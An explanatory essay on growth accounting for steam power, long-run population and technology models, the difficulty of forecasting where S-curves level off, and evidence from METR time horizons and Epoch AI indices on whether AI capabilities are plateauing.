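Engels wrote in 1845 that the steam engine and cotton machinery had given rise to an industrial revolution, and many historians have since put steam at the center of the story. Growth accounting, a way of dividing an economy's growth among its sources, gives steam a much smaller part. The standard equation for Britain in this period is

ΔY/Y = 0.4 ΔK/K + 0.6 ΔL/L + ΔA/A

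Y is output, L is labor and K is capital, such as machines and buildings (not the ceiling K of the logistic equation). Each fraction is a yearly growth rate. The weights 0.4 and 0.6 are roughly the shares of national income that go to capital owners and workers. The last term, total factor productivity, is the growth left after accounting for the extra capital and labor. It includes better technology, but also better organization and errors in the data.

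Crafts calculated steam's contribution by adding two effects. The first is that each worker had more steam power. Between 1870 and 1910, horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year and income from steam engines was 2.2 percent of national income, so this effect added 3.9 × 0.022, or about 0.09 percentage points a year. The second is that steam power became cheaper. The yearly cost of a horsepower fell by £3.90 in constant prices over the same period. Britain had 9.66 million steam horsepower in 1910, so the saving came to about £38 million, or 1.8 percent of GDP, which is about 0.05 points a year over forty years. Together, the two effects added about 0.14 points a year. Crafts did a similar calculation for railways.

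| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The figures are percentage points of yearly growth in output per worker. British output per worker grew by roughly 0.4 percent a year between 1780 and 1831, and steam accounted for at most about a twentieth of that. Its contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, with about two-thirds of the peak coming from railways. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), the published version of the study, places the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention and attributes the delay to the late arrival of high-pressure steam.

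Steam contributed little at first because Britain had little steam power. In 1800 steam supplied 35,000 of the country's 170,000 horsepower, and water supplied 120,000. Steam did not match water until 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the capital stock. As late as 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farms had hardly any.

Growth accounting leaves out spillovers, such as the gains to firms that could move into cities once they no longer needed a river. Crafts argues that these were negligible before 1850, because canals had already let Birmingham and Manchester grow, and inventors had designed the main textile machines for other sources of power. If he is right, counting spillovers would raise steam's contribution mainly after 1850. Growth accounting also can't show how Britain would have done without steam, since mill owners might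 have spent the money on more waterwheels. Both limitations make the estimate less precise, but 0.02 points would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for steam to be the main cause of growth before 1830.

Crafts rejects some historians' claim that a gap between steam and electricity caused a slowdown in late-Victorian Britain. The slower improvement of steam technology after 1870 took only about 0.1 percentage points a year off productivity growth. Over the same period, the spread of engines added 0.20 points a year to growth in output per industrial worker, up from 0.11 between 1830 and 1870. Installed steam power more than quadrupled between 1870 and 1907. But growth in railway capital per worker fell from 5.9 percent a year between 1850 and 1870 to 0.4 percent a year after that, because Britain had already built most of its network.

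### What kept the economy growing

Even at its peak, steam accounted for only about a third of the growth in British output per worker. Total output grew by 2.4 percent a year between 1831 and 1873. Crafts attributes 0.9 percentage points of that to more capital, 0.75 to more labor and 0.75 to total factor productivity, so more than two-thirds of the growth came from adding workers, machines and buildings.

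A companion paper, *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2004), attributes the whole acceleration in output per worker to technological change, once the new machinery that embodied it is included. Much of the acceleration must have come from technologies other than steam, because steam contributed so little until 1830.

Electricity came next. GE puts the efficiency of Thomas Edison's first power station, which opened in Manhattan in 1882, at 1.6 percent, about the same as Smeaton's engine of 1772. Electric motors eventually replaced steam engines on the factory floor, but steam turbines generated much of their power, so steam technology kept spreading after factories stopped using steam engines. According to Crafts, electricity gave its main boost to American growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations, while Watt's engine took about 80 years to do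 the same in Britain.

Computing and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. That was nearly twice steam's best contribution in Britain, although part of the gap reflects differences in how statisticians measure prices. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) treats steam, electricity and information technology as successive general-purpose technologies and thinks AI is likely to be another. General-purpose technologies are ones that people use across the economy, that keep improving and that prompt further inventions.

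Research also became less dependent on individual inventors. The Cornish reports were an early routine for finding improvements, and by 1900 German dye makers and American electrical firms were employing scientists in their own laboratories. Laboratories, engineers and investors can move to new problems when work on an old one yields little more, so a mature technology frees people and money for younger ones. Younger technologies can also use knowledge gained from older ones. Efforts to explain why some steam engines burned less coal than others led to thermodynamics, which later engineers used to design diesel engines and gas turbines.

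### Growth over the very long run

British industrialization was one episode in a much longer acceleration. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer modeled this acceleration as a feedback between population and ideas. An idea takes the same effort to discover however many people use it, so a world with twice as many potential inventors should improve its technology about twice as fast.

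The simplest version of the model has three parts. Output depends on technology A and population p, with land fixed:

Y = Apᵅ

Here α is between 0 and 1, so each extra person adds less than the one before. Next comes the assumption of Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until it has used up any gain in living standards. Income per head, Y/p, therefore always returns to the same subsistence level. If α is two-thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology ends up supporting about 3 percent more people at the same income. Finally, technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people:

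(dA/dt)/A = gp

where g is the research productivity of each person. Putting these together gives the growth rate of population:

(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1 − α)

The percentage growth rate is proportional to population, as in von Foerster's hyperbola, but now with a mechanism behind it.

Kremer compared the prediction with population estimates going back a million years. Some of these estimates are below, each with the average growth rate from its date to the next date in his full list.

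| Date | Population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% |
| AD 600 | 200 | 0.048% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Between 1700 and 1960, population rose about fivefold and its growth rate about sixfold, close to what the model predicts. Kremer also found that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with larger populations had faster technological change and population growth.

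The economist Charles Jones objected that the simple model predicts ever faster technological progress after the Second World War, when population was soaring, but productivity growth in those decades was flat or falling. He suggested that improvements get harder to find as technology advances. Kremer showed that population growth still accelerates over the long run in that case, only less sharply. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, population growth is proportional to about the two-thirds power of population.

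The acceleration ended with the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates fell first, so population grew quickly until birth rates fell too. In a fuller version of Kremer's model, population takes time to respond to better technology. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, people become richer as well as more numerous, and above a certain income they have fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s. More people could still produce more ideas, but the loop broke because the gains from those ideas went into higher incomes instead of proportionally more people.

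The evidence for the earlier period is weak. There are no census records from 5000 BC, and Kremer acknowledges that the population figures contain measurement error. Later papers are not always independent checks. DeLong (1998) repeats Kremer's finding that growth was roughly proportional to population until 1950, and Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, takes its population series from Kremer.

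Researchers also dispute whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* emphasizes that technology progressed very little for tens of thousands of years before farming. Kremer's own table shows signs of a jump. Between 10,000 BC and 5000 BC, the growth rate rose more than sevenfold while population rose by only a quarter. Growth was also slower in AD 600 than in 4000 BC, although the population was nearly thirty times as large. Farming and then industry may each have moved the world to a faster rate of growth, without a steady acceleration in between. The data are too rough to settle this, but on either account growth was much faster in 1960 than in 1700, and much faster in 1700 than in the Stone Age.

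The piston engine matured, as Newcomen's and the Cornish design had before it, and steam turbines later ran into limits of their own. It would be surprising if any machine could improve indefinitely. But a whole economy's growth rate can change for centuries, even as individual machines level off. British growth rose from 0.6 percent a year in the 1760s and 1770s to more than 2 percent for most of the nineteenth century, and world population growth climbed for most of the 260 years before its peak.

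## Can a plateau be foreseen from the early part of a curve?

The early part of an S-curve shows how fast something is growing, but it usually tells us very little about where growth will stop. Forecasts get much better once growth has passed its inflection point, or when forecasters know the ceiling from another source, as they did with Iowa's corn land.

### Why early data fit many ceilings

The table compares an exponential, which has no ceiling, with two logistic curves. All three use the earlier example's growth rate of 0.7 a year and starting value of 1.

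| Year | Exponential | Logistic, K = 10,000 | Logistic, K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| 7 | 134 | 133 | 118 |
| 9 | 545 | 516 | 353 |
| 11 | 2,208 | 1,809 | 689 |

In year 5 the exponential is 3 percent above the curve that will stop at 1,000. If each measurement is off by about 5 percent, nobody can tell the two apart. By year 7 the gap is 13 percent, but a forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower growth rate affects the early data in much the same way as a nearby ceiling. For example, an exponential with k = 0.694 stays within about 1.2 percent of the lower logistic curve throughout the first five years.

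Better measurements don't necessarily solve this. Three exact points are enough to identify a logistic curve, because it has only three unknowns: the growth rate, the ceiling and the date of the inflection point. But forecasters rarely know that the curve is logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, give an example of another S-curve:

dA/dt = kA × min(1, 2 − 2A/K)

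Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. It equals 1 until A reaches half the ceiling, K/2, so growth is exactly exponential up to that point. It then falls steadily to 0 as A approaches K. Whether K is 1,000 or 10,000, A follows the same path until it reaches 500, so even with perfect data from before then, no one could tell which ceiling applies.

Early data can also fail to reveal a plateau when the limit on growth has no effect early on. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in a population with a small group (10 percent of people) and a large one (90 percent). In the first epidemic, 30 percent of the small group and 80 percent of the large group were immune, and everyone who caught the disease became infectious after a day. In the second, 10 percent of the small group and nobody in the large group were immune, but people in the large group took ten days to become infectious.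 Only a quarter of the population could catch the disease in the first epidemic, compared with 99 percent in the second, yet the case counts matched for 18 days before diverging sharply. The first people to adopt a technology may likewise differ from those who come later, in which case their behavior is weak evidence of how many others will follow.

The team also tested how well a forecaster could do when the curve really was logistic. They took five noisy measurements from a curve with a ceiling of 1, stopping just before the inflection point, and estimated the ceiling. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88, rising to 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. They present this as evidence that knowing the process behind a curve helps. The evidence is weaker than it looks because their method started by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, so a forecaster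 who ignored the data would have averaged exactly 1, the true ceiling.

### When fitted S-curves work

Fits become much more accurate once the data reach the middle of the curve. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) ran about 35,000 fits on artificial data made by adding random errors to logistic curves. If the data covered at least half the curve and each point was accurate to within 10 percent, the estimated ceiling was off by less than 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence.

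In 2007 Modis gave the confidence level for the same result as 95 percent. The correct figure is probably 90 percent, because it appears in the original paper's abstract and Modis also wrote "nine times out of ten" in his book *Prediction* (1992). At 90 percent, one forecast in ten misses by more than 20 percent, twice as many as at 95 percent.

Even the lower figure is optimistic for real forecasts. All the artificial data came from logistic curves, so the simulations couldn't show what happens when growth follows some other shape. The rule is also hard to apply, because a forecaster must already know roughly where the ceiling is to tell whether the data cover half the curve.

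Curve-fitting programs tend to set the ceiling too low, so Modis fits each curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the fit with the highest ceiling, usually one that gives recent data the most weight. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later. Modis called this bad luck, and the error was within the expected margin.

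Modis defends S-curves for growth that fills a definite niche, arguing that niches always fill up under "natural circumstances". These include every kind of event that occurred in the period the data cover. If competitors regularly launched powerful new products in that period, another launch doesn't cast doubt on the forecast, but a nuclear war would.

But it is often unclear what the niche is. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue since its founding. On the first curve, revenue levels off and stays high, while on the second it peaks and then declines as the cumulative total approaches its ceiling. Modis preferred the second and thought the niche could well be half full by 2007, which would put revenue near its peak. Microsoft's yearly revenue has since risen from about $51 billion to more than $280 billion. Modis had allowed for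 an exception if Microsoft changed so much that it became a different "species". Its move into cloud computing might count, but a forecast is hard to prove wrong if its author can decide afterwards whether such an exception applies.

Sandberg and colleagues recommend learning as much as possible about what limits growth. A disease can't infect more people than there are, and in a simple model of an epidemic, new infections start to decline once this many people have had the disease:

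P(1 − 1/R₀)

In a simple epidemic model, the number of people infected at any one time starts to fall once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has caught the disease, where R₀ is the number of people each infected person infects at the start. If R₀ is 3, that share is two-thirds. New infections continue after this point, and about 94 percent of people eventually catch the disease. The model assumes that everyone mixes at random, and estimates of R₀ are poor early in an epidemic, when a forecast would be most useful.

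Forecasters who know nothing about the ceiling can treat the one they fit as a minimum. Early fits tend to place the inflection point close to the present, and a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at that point, so the fitted ceiling is often about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues regularly found that the true ceiling was far higher. This approach fails if growth meets strong resistance early, because the fitted ceiling may then be too high.

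### Plateaus that came later than expected

Epidemic forecasts in 2020 showed that a curve can fit early data closely and still predict the plateau badly. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fitted logistic curves to French cases from March 4 to March 20. Every fit had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is perfect, yet the projections were highly sensitive to the last data point. Lee, Lei and Mallick (2020), in *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, projected a final total of about 1.76 million American cases, while warning that such early predictions are often futile. The United States went on to record more than 100 million. Part of the error came from later waves of infection, which a single S-curve can't represent.

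Oil forecasts have a mixed record. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970, and passed that level almost half a century later only because of shale drilling. World production kept growing, and Sandberg and colleagues describe a steady stream of later papers that predicted an imminent peak. The amount of oil in the ground is finite, so production must have a ceiling, but knowing this is little help in predicting when it will peak.

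Solar power is the best-known case of forecasters expecting a plateau too soon. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a chart of successive projections by the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy. Each projection held the solar capacity installed per year roughly constant. Installations then grew, and the agency's next projection was flat again, from a higher starting point. A study of all the agency's yearly outlooks from 1993 to 2022, described by pv magazine, found that they projected energy demand fairly well but largely underestimated solar.

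The IEA corrected its forecasts in steps. *'Exceptional new normal'* (Evans, 2021) reports that the agency raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25 percent within six months. It then expected the world to keep adding renewable capacity at about the exceptional 2020 rate of 280 gigawatts a year. In 2025, by its own count, the world added 634 gigawatts of solar alone. The IEA based many of its projections on government policies, not on fitted S-curves, so its record is better evidence about cautious forecasters than about the logistic equation. Even its projections of flat annual installations did not imply a ceiling on total solar capacity, because constant installations add the same amount every year.

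Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two more examples of failed forecasts. The United Nations repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off in countries where they kept falling. In early 2026, a team fitted an S-curve to AI time horizons, and a newer model soon rose above the curve. Alexander picked these cases because they are striking failures, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. In Sood and colleagues' test of 25 technologies, a forecast of no change over five years beat almost every other model.

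Forecasts of AI progress cover a wider range. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with about 18 months of results, and some of the comparisons are below. FrontierMath tests mathematics, LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming, and superforecasters are people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

| Forecast | Expected | Result |
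|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
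| AI solves a major open mathematics problem (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd blames his low forecasts on two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he was unsure whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also underrated small gains. A rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test is a doubling, so at the same pace a score of 10 percent would next rise to 20, not 12.

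Todd chose which forecasts to score, and several were his own. Most of the forecasters expected slower progress rather than a ceiling, so their errors are not evidence against the S-curve itself. Their errors do show that a cautious forecast can be as wrong as an excited one. The forecasters were right about some things, including that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

### Growth that ended sooner than expected

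Other forecasters have extended growth too far. In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about a thousand nuclear reactors in the United States by 2000, but only about a hundred were running that year. Construction costs had risen, and demand for electricity had grown more slowly than planners expected.

Solar forecasters overestimated new installations in 2026, after years of underestimating them. In August, the research firm BloombergNEF was still forecasting 649 gigawatts of new solar capacity for the year, but it cut this to 556 at the end of November. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) attributes about 73 percent of the cut to China, where developers must now sell power through competitive auctions instead of receiving fixed payments. The IEA's estimate is similar at 547 gigawatts, which would be 14 percent below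 2025 and the first annual drop in more than a decade (Øvrebø, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, 2026).

Analysts had predicted the direction of this change but not its size. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the IEA expected installations to slow slightly between 2026 and 2028 because of policies in China and the United States. TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installations Set For 1st Annual Decline In 2026* reports that BloombergNEF forecast a 0.9 percent fall for 2026 and cited the same two countries. A curve fitted to past installations would have contained no information about those policies.

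The fall in installations does not mean solar power has reached a ceiling either. *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (pv magazine, 2026) reports a forecast by the trade group SolarPower Europe that total capacity will more than double to 6,600 gigawatts by the end of the decade. A year earlier, the group had forecast 7,100. The IEA expects yearly installations to recover to 632 gigawatts by 2030, almost exactly the 2025 level. This is another nearly flat forecast, and the agency's record is a reason to be skeptical of it.

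Todd found that company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress in AI. Events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Progress has also been about 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development, although AI companies' revenue has grown faster than in the scenario.

### Expecting a trend to last as long again

When nobody understands a trend, Alexander proposes falling back on Lindy's law, which is to expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. If rapid AI progress began in 2019, it had lasted seven years by 2026, so the rule gives it even odds of lasting another seven.

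The calculation assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. Let t be the trend's age and T its total length. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere between the start and the end, t/T is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which means that t/T is at most t/(t + s). Therefore

P(at least s more years) = t/(t + s)

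With t = 7 and s = 2, the chance that the trend lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78 percent. The chance that it ends within two years is therefore 22 percent, the figure in Alexander's post.

Alexander gets this number by assuming a Pareto distribution, which gives very long durations a substantial probability, and admits to not knowing what that means for AI. The formula above is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. Its median is seven more years, but its average is infinite because a few extremely long trends pull it up without limit. Alexander also says that the trend should last another seven years "on average". That would require an exponent of 2, and the chance of the trend ending within two years would then be 1 − (7/9)², or 40 percent.

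The starting date matters just as much. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win major image-recognition contests, gives a 13 percent chance that the trend ends within two years. Counting from the speedup in 2024 gives 50 percent. Alexander's version of the rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, which favors the later date. A trend can also end by accelerating further, so none of these percentages is the chance of a plateau.

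The rule doesn't account for other evidence, such as policy changes. Yearly solar installations had been rising for nearly two decades by the end of 2025, so the rule would have put the chance of a fall in 2026 at only about 5 percent. But analysts who knew about the new policies already expected a fall.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used the same reasoning in 1993 to estimate how long things will last. The physicist Carlton Caves objected that it should apply only to things with no identifiable time scale. For example, nobody would give an 80-year-old even odds of reaching 160, because people know roughly how long humans live. Sandberg and colleagues think the rule, used cautiously, can help estimate when an inflection point will come. But it is a poor guide to the height of the ceiling, because a logistic curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top, so a random moment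 is unlikely to fall near the halfway level.

The causes of AI progress are partly known too, as Alexander concedes. Analysts can estimate how many data centers companies will build and what they will cost, which helps them judge how long computing power can keep growing. They know much less about why larger models work better, or how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data. The 22 percent figure is calculated without any of this knowledge, so it is at best a starting point for someone who has not looked at the evidence.

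## Have AI capabilities begun to level off?

As of November 2026, AI capabilities have not leveled off in programming or mathematics, where researchers measure them best. Scores on many tests have flattened, but this happens on any test with a maximum score once models answer almost everything correctly. Measures with no maximum score show no plateau. Researchers have much less evidence about work that depends on judgment, where models are weaker.

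### Why test scores flatten

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI models. The research group Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), calculates the chance that a model solves a given problem as

p = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, θ is the model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the problem separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

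Suppose that every problem in a benchmark has a = 1 and b = 0, and that the best model's ability rises by 2 every year.

| Year | Ability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% |
| 5 | 6 | 99.8% |

The score follows an S-curve even though ability rises at a constant rate, so the 10-point gain in year 4 reflects as much progress as the 38-point gain in year 3. Someone who saw only the scores could easily mistake the top of the test for the limit of the technology. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The top score on the mathematics test FrontierMath is 94 percent, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

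*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places many benchmarks on one scale by estimating every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. The approach comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). For example, GPT-5 mini scored 78 percent on a practice version of a high-school mathematics contest and 19 percent on FrontierMath. Results like these show how much harder FrontierMath is, so once models reach the top score on the contest, their FrontierMath scores can extend the same scale.

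Epoch AI uses this method to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The scores have no meaning on their own, but Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. The index has no maximum, as long as people keep writing harder tests.

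### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, compares AI models with people by estimating each model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the procedure in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR pays software engineers to attempt each task, usually about four times in total, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 percent of the tasks, it couldn't get a valid time and used an expert's estimate instead. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

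For each model, METR fits a logistic regression:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

In this equation p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. METR estimates α and β from the model's results. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side is zero at that point, so

h = 2^(α/β)

β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts its average at roughly 0.6 in the organization's original tests. With that value, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 77 percent of 15-minute tasks and 23 percent of four-hour tasks. It reaches 80 percent only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

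The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a task takes people, and models usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

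In March 2025, METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) then enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The change in tasks also changed the trend:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
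|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 2019 trend for the new tasks relies on old measurements for models from before 2023. The doubling time should get longer under a logistic curve, but it got shorter on both sets of tasks.

### An S-curve fitted to the time horizon

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that a plateau was nevertheless just as plausible. They took 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

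h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where d is a model's release date and γ is the ceiling. The best fit had its inflection point on June 6, 2025, so on this curve growth had already been slowing for months. They presented this as an alternative to METR's exponential, which they also considered plausible, and said that their goal was to show how fragile such forecasts are. The later conference version has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

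They also built a two-part model to explain why growth might look exponential and then stop:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is a model's ability without reasoning, and "reasoning" is zero for models not trained to reason. When Ge and colleagues modeled each part as an S-curve, the inflection point for base ability fell on November 21, 2024, soon after the first reasoning model came out, and the one for reasoning fell on June 6, 2026. On this account, gains from reasoning masked the slowdown in base models because they began at about the same time. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattened. As they acknowledge, the flattening is an assumption of the model, because both parts must saturate and there is no third part to replace them.

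Ge and colleagues compared how closely five curves fit the 15 horizons. The right-hand column is the square root of the middle column, in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 min |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 | 14 min |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 min |
| Two-part model with flexible curves | 512 | 23 min |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 min |

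The S-curves look much better in the table, but Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair because the curves were fitted in different ways. They fitted the two-part models to successes and failures on individual tasks, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Only the single S-curve was fitted to minimize the error that the table reports. The two-part model with exponentials reduces to METR's exponential when γ₂ shrinks to zero, so it should be able to match the data at least as well, yet its error is eight times as large. All five curves were also tested on the same 15 AI models used to fit them, so the errors measure how well each curve describes the past, not how well it forecasts.

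Measuring errors in minutes gives the newest models most of the influence on the fitted curve. Suppose a curve predicts 8 minutes for an older model whose horizon is 4 minutes, and 180 minutes for a newer model whose horizon is 170. The first prediction is off by a factor of two and the second by only 6 percent, but the squared errors are 16 and 100, so the second counts about six times as much against the curve. If errors are measured in logarithms instead, being off by a factor of two counts the same for every model.

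A logarithmic scale suits these data better because METR's uncertainty grows in proportion to the horizon. METR estimated a horizon of 5.4 minutes for an early GPT-4, with a 95 percent interval of 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval of 81 to 411 minutes. Both intervals extend roughly a factor of two in each direction. A curve's typical error of 5 minutes is therefore far smaller than the uncertainty in the newest models' horizons.

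The inflection point itself depends on very few measurements. The longest horizon rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 94 for OpenAI's o3 in April, or about 22 minutes a month. It then rose to 173 by November, or about 11 minutes a month, which looks like a slowdown. But when METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 again on the same tasks with different testing software, it got 59 and 78 minutes. With those figures, the gain is about 11 minutes a month before April and 13 after it. (METR did not rerun GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so this comparison is rough.)

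People who followed the percentage growth rate at the time also saw no slowdown. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* estimated that the horizon was doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. Greenblatt had thought much faster progress was possible, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by then, and was struck that no very large jump had occurred.

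Newer models soon passed the single S-curve's ceiling. Horizons were about 100 minutes at the fitted inflection point in June 2025, so the ceiling must have been about twice that, 200 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. It was not among the 15 models, although METR had published its result seven weeks before the paper. That result alone was inconclusive because its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

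Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reports that it had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By then METR was using its larger task set, which had raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. Raising the single S-curve's fitted ceiling by the same proportion gives a little over five hours, about the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. That ceiling had probably proved too low within weeks of publication, as is usual for early fits. The two-part model lasted longer because it predicted no plateau until after the middle of the year.

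### Testing for a change of speed

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a better test, judging curves by how well they predicted results that had not been used to fit them. It compared eight curves. One was a straight line, two allowed the slope to change either when reasoning models arrived or at a date determined by the fitting process, and five bent upward, from a slight curve to a hyperbola. For METR's data, Epoch AI used the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line there means ordinary exponential growth.

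Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a record and measured its errors on later models. It then added one more data point and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the six months after the fitted data ended. For the time horizon, the earliest fit used only data up to January 2024, before any reasoning model existed.

Progress had accelerated on three of the four metrics: ECI, the time horizon and an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks. The most accurate forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the upward-bending curves were nearly as accurate, so the exact growth rate remained uncertain.

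The exception was WeirdML, which asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems. A single straight line fitted its results best, which means progress was steady. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not trained them much for such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in pace.

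The agreement among the other three metrics is weaker evidence than it appears. ECI and the mathematics index both include FrontierMath and the practice mathematics contest, so good results on those tests raise two of the three metrics. All three also concentrate on programming and mathematics. The study didn't test an S-curve directly, because none of its eight curves has a ceiling. It could still detect a slowdown, because two of the curves allowed a gentler slope after a break.

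Ge and colleagues agree with Epoch AI that reasoning models sped up progress considerably in late 2024, but they expected the effect to fade as reasoning matured. Epoch AI found that it had not faded by April 2026, but the two-part model also predicts no fading by that date. Only results from later in 2026 could distinguish between the two accounts.

### METR's harder tasks

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the most capable models reliably. METR estimates the length of task at which a model fails half the time, so it needs enough tasks that the model fails. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model solves nearly every task, the result is a wide uncertainty interval, which can run from a few hours to several days, rather than a plateau. Harder tasks are expensive to make, since timing two people on each of 50 tasks that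 take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of expert work.

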